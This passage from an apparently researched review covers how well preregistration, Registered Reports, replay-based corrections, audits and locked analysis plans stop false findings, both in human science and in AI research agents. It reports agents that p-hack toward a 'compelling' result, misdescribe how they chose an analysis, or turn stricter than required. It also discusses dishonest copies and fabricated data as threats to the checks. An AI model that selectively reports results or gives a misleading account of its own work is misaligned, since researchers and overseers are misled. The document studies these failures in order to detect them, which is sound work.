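Suppose the copies choose the original analysis in 30 of 100 favourable subsamples and in 10 of 100 unfavourable ones. If the programme had no effect, 2% of datasets would be favourable and 98% unfavourable, so the agent would choose this analysis at an overall rate of

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.104.

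The selection multiplier is the rate in the favourable group divided by the overall rate:

0.30 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 2.9.

The corrected p-value is the original one times the multiplier, or about 0.058, so the finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Whole numbers make the reason easier to see. Out of 1,000 datasets with no effect, about 20 would give this analysis a p-value of 0.02 or less. The agent would report the analysis for 6 of those 20 and for 98 of the other 980. Readers would therefore see it 104 times, and the p-value would be 0.02 or less in 6 of those cases, or 5.8%.

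If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change, no matter how many other analyses the agent tried. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is favourable, the corrected p-value is 1. The method therefore penalises an agent only for letting the results affect its choice.

Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of New Jersey's minimum wage increase. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had raised employment in fast-food restaurants (p = 0.025). In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis for 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. This gave a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper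 bound on the corrected p-value was 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, so its p-value needed no correction. In nearly all its replays, it declined to lead with the most compelling result.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues tested how often agents report false findings by simulating 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of its nine outcomes. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study and told them to explore the data freely. Four frontier agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time.

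| Agent | Reports led by a significant finding | Of those, agent corrected for multiple tests | Of those, opening gave the corrected p-value | Of those, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Someone who read only the opening therefore got little warning from the agents' own corrections. These corrections are also statistically unreliable, because an agent counts only the tests it ran, not those it would have run if the data had looked different. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053. The agent's count ranged from 6 to 194 when it analysed subsamples of the same data.

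An agent's account of its own choices isn't a good substitute for replays either. In an analysis of immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check", then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". In replays, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was at least as favourable as the original. Correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding was still statistically significant.

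On the simulated trials, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the full replay correction with only one model, GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays per dataset, the correction reduced the rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. They also tested it on data from three published economics studies, in which they had shuffled the treatment or invented one so that there was no effect to find. There the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. These rates are low partly because the method gives no estimate when none of the replays chooses the original analysis, and counts the finding as not significant. This happened in 19 of the 99 usable simulated trials.

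The correction also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test was significant in 49.5% of trials. Repeating the agent's chosen analysis on a new dataset of the same size would have succeeded 68% of the time, and a test of employment chosen in advance succeeded 79% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the corrected test reached 88% and the planned test 99%. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters therefore does better with a plan, but the agent had to find that outcome among nine, at two points in time.

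Miao and colleagues propose a different check, which compares the reported result with many other defensible analyses of the same data. Their "m-value" is the probability that another analysis path would produce a claim at least as extreme. To estimate it, they run agents with different beliefs and record every analysis the agents consider. The estimate depends on which agents the researcher includes, and the beliefs may stop having an effect as models change. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, 22 of 37 reports from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a significant result that matched the assigned belief, but none from Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. The m-value for GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding was an unremarkable 0.23, even though replays showed that its choice had depended on the result.

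### What the correction takes for granted

The replay method assumes that selection is stable, meaning the multiplier measured on small subsamples also holds for the full dataset. An agent might react to a pattern that is visible among 2,000 people but not among 200, and extra replays would not fix that. The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough to measure, which is unlikely if the prompt is as open as "find me something interesting". The data must also consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants. This excludes time series, so the method couldn't have checked Shin's growth forecasts.

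The researcher must also have written the prompt without being influenced by the data. If they reword the prompt and run the agent again because they dislike the first answer, they add a selection step that the replays don't reproduce.

Finally, the method assumes that agents report accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". The submitted program must carry out the stated analysis, and each copy must judge correctly whether its analysis matches the original. A dishonest copy could weaken the correction by falsely claiming matches on unfavourable subsamples. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model make these comparisons. This guards against mistaken matches, but the agents must still describe their own analyses accurately.

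Replays also take many runs. Miao and colleagues report that one agent analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. At that rate, 640 replays would cost about $1,075 and use 160 hours of agent time. That is affordable for a finding that someone intends to publish. It is much less practical as a training signal, since scoring 1,000 attempts would take 640,000 further runs. A developer could instead replay only a random sample of findings.

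### Enforced audits in materials discovery

Another way to check agents is to require them to pass audits as they work. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, tested whether enforcing this requirement makes a difference. Sixteen separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 searched a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic molecules). Each had up to a week to find the material that could store and release the most methane.

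Kim randomly assigned eight agents to work under seven enforced checks, which included investigating suspiciously high capacities, checking that structures were physically sensible, rerunning their main result and submitting to random audits. The other eight received the same scientific norms without enforcement. Before the experiment, Kim audited the database for defective entries and hid the findings from all the agents.

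| What the agents did | Enforced checks | Norms only |
|---|---|---|
| Reran their main calculation from saved files | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Acts of verification of four other kinds | 11 | 8 |
| Exploratory acts, such as trying to disprove their own claim | 10 | 17 |
| Named the same defective entry as the best material | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Recognised that this entry was incomplete | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

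Enforcement clearly made the agents rerun their results, but the differences in other kinds of verification were small. Agents without enforcement explored more, though this could be due to chance. Kim found no improvement in the validity of the conclusions, but the experiment had almost no power to detect one because nearly every agent made the same mistake.

The mistake came from the database. The real crystal contains negatively charged ions between its layers, but the people who prepared the entry had removed them along with the solvent. In the simulation, methane could fill the space the ions had left. Fifteen agents reported capacities between 206.7 and 207.2 cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of material, while the best material with a sound entry reached about 199. The sixteenth avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry. At least ten agents noticed something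 odd about the structure but took it as an explanation for the high capacity. One calculated that the copper atoms had a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that weren't in the file.

Apart from this entry, the free search worked well. The agents' strategies differed widely, with some screening about a hundred structures and others about 5,000. Yet when Kim independently measured 2,344 sound structures, the nine best were all materials that at least one agent had reported.

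The sixteen agents were in effect replays of one another, and their close agreement on the defective entry was misleading. A replay correction would also have missed the error, because every copy of the agent would have inherited it from the same data. Kim's own audit caught it by testing whether the charges in each input structure balanced. A plan fixed in advance would have helped only if it had required such a test and someone had enforced it.

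### Recomputing the results

If nobody can rely on the agent's own report, a party that the agent doesn't control can rerun the work instead. That party keeps the original data, runs the agent's code on its own computers and compares the output with the paper. In Kim's experiment, a separate controller program reran every agent's main calculation before scoring. But Ding and colleagues found that most systems don't release the random seeds or execution traces needed to rerun their work.

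Looking for each reported number in the agent's files takes less work, but it can miss misattributed numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced by hand 256 numerical claims from papers that agents had written for the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that checked only whether a number was present would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

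Their own program also checks whether the words around a number match its source. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them were traceable. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and the annotators judged that most of the rest were traceable too, so a developer who penalised every uncertified number would mostly punish honest reporting. A correctly traced number can also come from an unsound experiment, as Kim's defective entry illustrates.

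### Invented data and costly experiments

Checking after the fact works best when an honest agent analyses an existing dataset that someone else holds. The replay method corrects for selection even if it was unintentional, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the agent searched.

The multiplier may not catch invented data. Suppose an agent is assigned to measure 200 samples but instead makes up values that show a large effect. Nearly every subsample will then show the effect too. If the copies choose the original analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier is 1 and the false finding passes unchanged. Rerunning the code on the invented data reproduces the false result exactly. Only new measurements, or independent evidence of how the agent obtained the old ones, would reveal the fraud. The study contracts of Waks and Glocker have the same limitation if the agent can tamper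 with the measurements.

Experiments that take too much computing time or money to repeat are also hard to check this way. Each of Kim's agents had a budget of 1,610 processor hours and $280. Replaying one such search 640 times could use about a million processor hours and $179,000. Kim estimates that simulating every structure in the database would take only 22,873 processor hours, far less than the replays. In a laboratory, there may be nothing to replay, because the agent's choices determine which data exist.

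The alternative is to record the work while it happens. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a log that ties each action to the agent that took it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence, so that nobody can later change an entry without detection. The log proves only what the system recorded at the time, but if an agent had fabricated its measurements with a script, an auditor could find the script there. Because nobody has to repeat the experiment, such a log is a more realistic check than hundreds of replays when a laboratory can afford only one run, and writing the plan first adds very little to the cost.

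## What preregistration and Registered Reports have done in human science

Papers from studies that used trial registries or Registered Reports contain more null results than other papers, especially when the journal has promised to publish whatever the results. It is hard to tell how much of the difference these practices caused, because researchers mostly chose whether to adopt them. Audits have also found that many researchers departed from their registered plans without telling readers.

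### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

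A heart trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of arteries. An investigator who hasn't registered a main outcome can wait for the results and then present the best one as the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin checked how much this freedom could have helped the later investigators. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, some other cardiovascular measure showed a significant benefit. If those 12 included neither of the two trials with a positive main result, a free choice of outcome could have raised the number of positive trials to 14 of 25, or 56%, which is almost exactly the earlier rate.

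Some rival explanations don't fit the results well. The later trials were not tested against stronger treatments, since 64% used a placebo for comparison, about the same as the 60% before. Drug companies contributed to nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Either could also help explain the change. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that their design can't show what caused it.

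ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials on their list were first funded before that year. Many of the investigators probably registered trials that were already under way. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the original designs.

Other studies of medical trials disagree about the effect of registration. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, cite two. In an unpublished 2015 study, Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration, and found no change near the significance thresholds. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of drug trials to favour the sponsor's product.

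The 8% figure also looks unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* reports that, among 35 fertility trials from four leading medical journals, the share with null results rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. The 60% figure comes from only five trials, but if the rise is real, something other than registration must explain it, because leading journals had required registration since 2005.

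### Why Registered Reports contain fewer positive results

Registering a trial doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study of antidepressant trials in which 98% of the positive trials were published, compared with 48% of the negative ones. A journal that accepts a Registered Report can't later reject it because the result is null, so Registered Reports should change what gets published more than registration alone does.

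Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They found the ordinary papers by searching 633 journals for phrases such as "test the hypothesis". The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

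Researchers may bring different hypotheses to the two formats. Guaranteed publication is most valuable to researchers who suspect a null result, while those confident of a positive result have less reason to wait for an extra round of review. Many Registered Reports also repeat earlier studies whose findings were already in doubt, but the gap stayed nearly as large when Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications.

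Some arithmetic shows how far a difference in hypotheses could explain the gap. If a fraction t of the hypotheses are true and researchers publish every result of a single planned test, then

share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05.

With 80% power, the 44% in Registered Reports implies that t is about 0.52, so roughly half of the hypotheses were true. No value of t gives the 96% in ordinary papers, because 80% power would produce only 80% positive results even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to test almost only true hypotheses with a power of at least 96%, which very few studies have. Selective reporting or publication must therefore account for part of the gap, though the figures don't show how much.

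Early Registered Reports in parapsychology offer another way around this problem. If telepathy doesn't exist, the hypotheses in both formats are equally false, so better hypotheses can't explain a higher success rate in the ordinary papers. Wiseman and colleagues compared the two formats over 17 years of the *European Journal of Parapsychology* and concluded that advance review had probably reduced questionable practices. They call their evidence circumstantial because the researchers who ran the studies chose which format to use.

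O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields to two ordinary papers. The Registered Reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses, and they more often followed open research practices. In a closer reading of 12 papers of each kind, O'Mahony found signs of HARKing only in the ordinary papers. Within both formats, papers with more positive findings were cited more, so results can still affect citations even when they don't affect a journal's decision to publish.

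Ordinary preregistration, without a promise to publish, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two earlier comparisons in psychology. In one, 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others had positive results, and in the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. Both preregistered groups included some Registered Reports, which may have produced much of the difference. The paper's own comparison found no lower share of positive results in preregistered studies than in similar studies that were not preregistered.

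### Ratings of quality, and the missing randomised trial

Registered Reports would be no improvement if they produced more null results by attracting sloppy studies, because a badly run experiment can easily miss a real effect. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) announced a study of this question by Soderberg and colleagues. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports that the team recruited 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports from psychology and neuroscience and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The reviewers scored each paper on 19 criteria, eight of them before seeing the results.

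The reviewers rated the Registered Reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis and for overall quality. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and the ordinary papers didn't score higher on any criterion. About half of the comparison papers came from the same authors or the same journal as the Registered Report, which makes it less likely that the ratings differ only because better scientists prefer the format. But the same scientist may save the most carefully planned project for a Registered Report. The Center for Open Science promotes the format, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

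A randomised trial would settle who benefits from Registered Reports, and the US National Science Foundation has funded one, which HigherGov lists as *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*. The resulting project, described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, tests a related policy for papers already under review. Each participating journal runs its own trial, and in 2025 the Center was still inviting journals to join. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented that June, found the evidence in psychology promising but limited.

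### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Economists register many trials without saying how they will analyse them, so researchers can separate the effect of registration from that of a detailed analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles, covering the randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan.

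Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking by counting the results that barely passed the 5% significance threshold and those that barely missed it, using narrow bands of equal width. If researchers report what they find, the two counts should be about equal. An excess of results that barely passed suggests that someone adjusted the analysis until it passed, or that journals rejected the near misses. Results from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to barely pass, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449).

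They also estimated how much a significant result improved the chances of publication.

| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result was to be published |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered, without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Registered, with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

Registration made no difference on its own, but having a plan seemed to help. Results from registered trials with a plan were also about 10 percentage points less likely to land just above the 5% threshold than results from registered trials without one.

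This second finding is weaker than it looks, because it disappears at the 10% threshold and trials with a plan didn't differ significantly from unregistered trials. The contrast comes partly from how poorly the trials registered without a plan did. Researchers who want credit for registering but don't want to be tied down may be the ones who skip the plan. If so, a plan is a sign of what kind of researcher wrote it and may not change what anyone does. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because researchers who now skip them would write them too.

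Many registrations were too vague to constrain the researchers. Some economists listed their main outcome as "health outcomes", which covers almost any measure of health, while others named a specific one, such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. In eight of the 83 articles, none of the main estimates concerned a registered outcome.

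### Switching outcomes in medical trials

Medical registries require more detail than the economists' registry, so an outsider can check whether a published paper matches its registration. For six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial in five of the world's leading medical journals. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guidelines, which require authors to report every outcome they planned and to declare any changes. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

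Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. The researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Trials needing a correction | Letters published |
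|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The *British Medical Journal* published the letters only as online comments, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish them. Some editors defended their journals' actions. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

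Goldacre and colleagues didn't test whether the switches made the trials look more successful, but an earlier review they cite did. Eight of the studies it covered had checked the direction of the changes, and in half of the trials the switch favoured a significant result. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes the investigators had measured.

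### Undisclosed changes in psychology

Psychologists who preregister have a similar record. From 2015, the journal *Psychological Science* awarded a badge to papers with a preregistered plan, though nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first 23 papers to earn the badge, which had 38 plans between them. They set aside 11, four because they couldn't identify the final version and seven because the plan left out something basic, such as the statistical analysis.

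In two of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers followed their plan in every respect. In one, they disclosed all of their changes, and in the other 24, they made at least one change that they didn't fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding participants.

Some of these changes were trivial. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake, which they disclosed. Other researchers said that removing duplicate responses from the same computer was too standard to mention. Claesen and colleagues asked the original researchers to check the findings, changed 14 of 162 judgements as a result, and stressed that an undisclosed change isn't evidence of p-hacking. But a reader who trusts the badge won't know that the analysis changed, so they can't judge whether the change mattered.

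The record has improved little, if at all, since then. A review of gambling studies that Claesen and colleagues cite found undisclosed changes in 65% of 20 studies preregistered between 2017 and 2020, with some improvement over that period. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it checked had followed the plan or disclosed every change. *Psychological Science* has since dropped the badge, partly because authors could earn it with a plan that had hardly any detail.

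Some researchers may not disclose departures from their preregistered plans because admitting them can make a study seem less credible. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of psychologists who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would damage their study's credibility, and 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them.

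### Registering late, and a retraction

A plan constrains the analysis only if it comes before the results. By January 2020, economists had registered about 2,165 trials with the American Economic Association, but only 1,153 of them in advance. Timing is also a problem in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, who counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended. Only 29 of the 83 trials were registered before they began. An economist who registers halfway through may already have seen some of the data.

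Brodeur and colleagues had the same problem with their own study. They wrote a plan after collecting the test statistics but before checking which trials were preregistered. They admit they can't prove they hadn't already run the analysis, so they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory. A timestamp shows when a researcher uploaded a plan, but outsiders can't tell what work the team had already done.

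The best-known failure involved some of the leading advocates of preregistration. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that several laboratories had discovered new effects in social psychology and replicated them at a high rate. The team, which included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, credited rigorous practices such as preregistration and stated that it had preregistered its analyses.

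Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked this against the project's public files and found no preregistration of the analyses behind the main claim. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". According to one of the critics, the team had designed the project to study something else, the tendency of effects to shrink when researchers repeat an experiment.

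Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, searched for preregistrations of the pilot studies the paper mentioned and found only a handful. Two of the original peer reviewers had asked about the pilots before publication. The files were public and eventually exposed the problem, but only after outsiders had done a great deal of unpaid work and the journal had investigated for more than seven months.

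### Whether a plan can improve a bad hypothesis

Some critics think preregistration would do little for science even if everyone followed their plans. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that psychology's trouble is weak theories. If a theory doesn't clearly imply a prediction, a researcher who registers the prediction has only recorded a guess, and a successful guess is little evidence for the theory. In *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021), Devezer and colleagues add that statistics can be valid without preregistration, as long as the calculation accounts for how the analyst used the data. Gunsilius and colleagues' replay correction for agents follows the same principle by adjusting the p-value for how the agent chose its analysis.

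Preregistration reduces false positives, but it doesn't make a weak theory more likely to be true. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 far-fetched hypotheses, of which one is true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If they all follow their plans, they should get about 50 false positives and, most likely, one true positive. If they instead p-hack as freely as the simulated researcher of Simmons and colleagues, with a false-positive rate of 61%, they should get about 609 false positives. Preregistration therefore removes more than nine-tenths of the false findings, but a reader still shouldn't believe the findings that remain, because about 98% of them are false. If half of the hypotheses had been true, 94% of the findings from the planned studies would have been correct.

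The statistician Andrew Gelman makes a similar point in a comment on Hullman's article. He preregisters some studies and finds preregistration useful, but thinks it can improve only science that is already good. It may still help indirectly, because researchers who can't easily get striking results from a sloppy study have less reason to run one.

### Whether a plan gets in the way

Another objection is that plans slow down discovery. The psychologist Richard Shiffrin, one of Szollosi's co-authors, argues that most progress comes from unexpected results and that registration is burdensome. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* replies that researchers who preregister can still pursue an unexpected result, as long as readers can tell that it was unexpected. It also suggests that Shiffrin has confused preregistration with Registered Reports, which take much more time.

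Daniel Lakens, who co-wrote the comparison of Registered Reports with ordinary papers, goes further in *When and How to Deviate from a Preregistration* (2024). He argues that researchers should sometimes depart from their plan because following it would give a worse answer, for instance when something unforeseen happens, when the plan contains a mistake or omission, or when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Readers need to know about the change so they can judge whether it also made a positive result easier to get.

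One of the studies that Claesen and colleagues examined is a good example of how to disclose a deviation from a preregistered plan. The researchers excluded eight participants under a rule in their plan, then excluded four more who clearly hadn't followed the instructions. They disclosed the extra exclusions and reported that the results stayed the same with those four people included. Readers don't have to trust the researchers' motives, because they can also see the result of the planned analysis.

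Registered Reports allow authors less freedom. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, although Binney and colleagues point out that they can add exploratory analyses if they label them. The format therefore suits studies that test a definite hypothesis better than projects whose next step depends on the last result. Waks and Glocker propose adaptation policies for agents, which are meant to preserve flexibility by having the permitted changes agreed in advance.

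Registered Reports are rare in AI research. In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Gundersen (2021) checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered Registered Reports. The column lists several reasons why the format might not suit the field. Some AI research is theoretical or exploratory, conferences have a single deadline with no room for two rounds of review, and researchers may lose credit for a new idea while waiting for approval.

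Despite the column's title, Gundersen finds no convincing case against Registered Reports and concludes that AI journals should offer them for experiments that test a hypothesis. The column reports that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences are experimental, and cites studies in which claimed advances in recommender systems and image generation didn't hold up.

### Which of these failures would carry over to agents

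Much of what went wrong depended on how slowly people check each other's work. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to compare a single trial with its plan. A program could compare an agent's frozen plan with its log in seconds, at least for details such as the number of runs, the exclusion rule and the choice of test. Slow review would also matter less, because an agent can wait for a grader without missing a conference or losing a job.

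Logging could also prove that the plan came first, which Brodeur and colleagues couldn't do. If an agent can reach the data only through a system that records every request, the log shows whether it looked at the data before registering its plan. But the person in charge of the agent could still run an unlogged copy, see what works, and then start the official study with a suitable plan.

In human science, the pressure to find something comes from careers. A developer who ignores results when setting rewards and grants doesn't have to reproduce that pressure for AI agents. But O'Mahony's citation figures suggest the pressure could easily return, since even a result-blind journal has readers who prefer positive findings.

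Vague plans would be just as much of a problem with AI agents. A hash proves that nobody has changed the words "health outcomes", but the agent can still choose among dozens of measures that fit them, so someone has to judge before the work starts whether the plan is specific enough. The developer also has to be careful about penalizing departures from the plan. Psychologists seem to hide changes partly because disclosing them hurts their credibility, and an agent that loses reward for every departure would have a reason to write plans so loose that nothing counts as one.

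A complete record also helps only if someone acts on it. Two of the five medical journals rejected every correction they received, and Protzko and colleagues' files were public while their paper circulated as a success for open science. A developer who logs everything an agent does but still bases rewards on the report alone would repeat that mistake.

Agents have one clear advantage for research on these questions, because a developer can give copies of the same agent the same task and data, and require a frozen plan from half of them. Nobody has been able to assign scientists at random to preregister or not, so differences between the people or their hypotheses could explain the result of every comparison in this field.

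## Whether frozen plans stop agents from reporting false findings, and what they cost

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, came close to that experiment by giving the same agents the same data with and without a decision rule. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight variables that might predict them. It could build a forecasting model, and then had to judge whether the model would beat a forecast equal to the average of past returns. In 110 datasets nothing predicted the returns, so every positive conclusion was false. In another 80, one variable explained 1% of the variation in returns.

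Without a rule, the agents decided for themselves how much evidence to require. Liu added a one-sentence rule telling them to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried.

| Agent | False positives without the rule | False positives with the rule | Real effects found without the rule | Real effects found with the rule |
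|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule removed nearly all the false findings, but Sol and Terra also lost most of the real ones. Some loss is unavoidable, because demanding stronger evidence means missing more weak effects. Liu compared the agents with a standard regression test that was about equally strict. At Opus's false-positive rate, that test would find about 39% of the real effects, so Opus lost no more than it had to. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would find about 25%, while Sol found 6% and Terra 15%.

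Sol and Terra were therefore stricter than the rule required. A fuller plan might have prevented this, since the sentence named a significance level but no test. The standard test, at its usual setting, found 56% of the real effects in the same datasets, with 8% false positives. The comparison somewhat favours the test, because the real effects were all of the simple kind it is designed to detect.

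Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose Terra investigates 1,000 questions and 100 of them involve a real effect. Without the rule, it would report 71 real effects and 369 false ones. With the rule, it would report 15 real effects and 9 false ones, and the share of its findings that are correct would rise from 16% to about 62%. If 500 of the questions involve a real effect, the share rises from 63% to 94%, but Terra misses 280 more real effects while avoiding 200 false ones.

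### A locked plan with five checks

Liu's rule fixed only the standard of evidence. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research that locks the whole analysis and doesn't let the language model decide what to report.

Suppose the question is whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The language model turns this into a machine-readable plan to compare patients with dementia to cognitively normal people, adjusting for age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner. The plan includes the prediction that patients will have a smaller hippocampal volume and specifies a single test, to be run on a dataset called ADNI and repeated on another called OASIS3. The system hashes and locks the plan before it reads any outcome data. Fixed scripts calculate every result, and the language model only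 writes the summary. Another program discards any number in the summary that differs from the recorded result.

The finding then has to pass up to five checks, which Wei and colleagues call gates.

| Gate | The hippocampus finding passes if |
|---|---|
| Multiplicity | The difference is still significant after correction for every test the agent ran |
| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for any recorded difference in site, scanner or software between patients and controls |
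| Power | The design had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference |
| Stability | At least 60% of 24 reasonable alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | The second dataset also shows a significant difference in the predicted direction |

The multiplicity gate corrects for the largest of three counts: the tests the plan declares, the tests in the agent's log, and the measures the scripts analysed. If the plan declares one test but the log contains 20, the gate corrects for 20. The system withholds a claim if the records don't show how the agent arrived at it. For the power gate, a "modest difference" is 0.3 standard deviations, which takes about 175 people per group to detect in a simple comparison. The stability gate's alternative analyses vary the adjustments for head size and site, the treatment of extreme values, and the type of regression.

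Researchers choose one of three reporting standards before they see any results. Screen requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full requires all five gates.

### Whether the lock or the checks made the difference

To test the system, Wei and colleagues assembled 489 claims, each with a locked plan and the data to run it. They built a flaw into 150 of them. In 42, the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites. Another 42 presented the best of many tests as if it were the only one, and 42 used shuffled diagnoses. The other 24 had too few participants or an effect that failed to replicate. Language models and human experts searched for published evidence on the unflawed claims and found enough to label 96 as supported or unsupported.

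The main comparison covers the 150 flawed claims and 46 labelled claims about a single brain measure. The literature supports 31 of the 46. The alternatives tested were a fixed rule for grading evidence (VERITAS), a panel of three language-model reviewers (NeuroClaw), a single language-model judge, and a filter that accepted any claim that was significant in every dataset. Wei and colleagues adapted the first two from existing agents.

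| Method | Flawed claims accepted | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| NeuroClaw panel | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| Language-model judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
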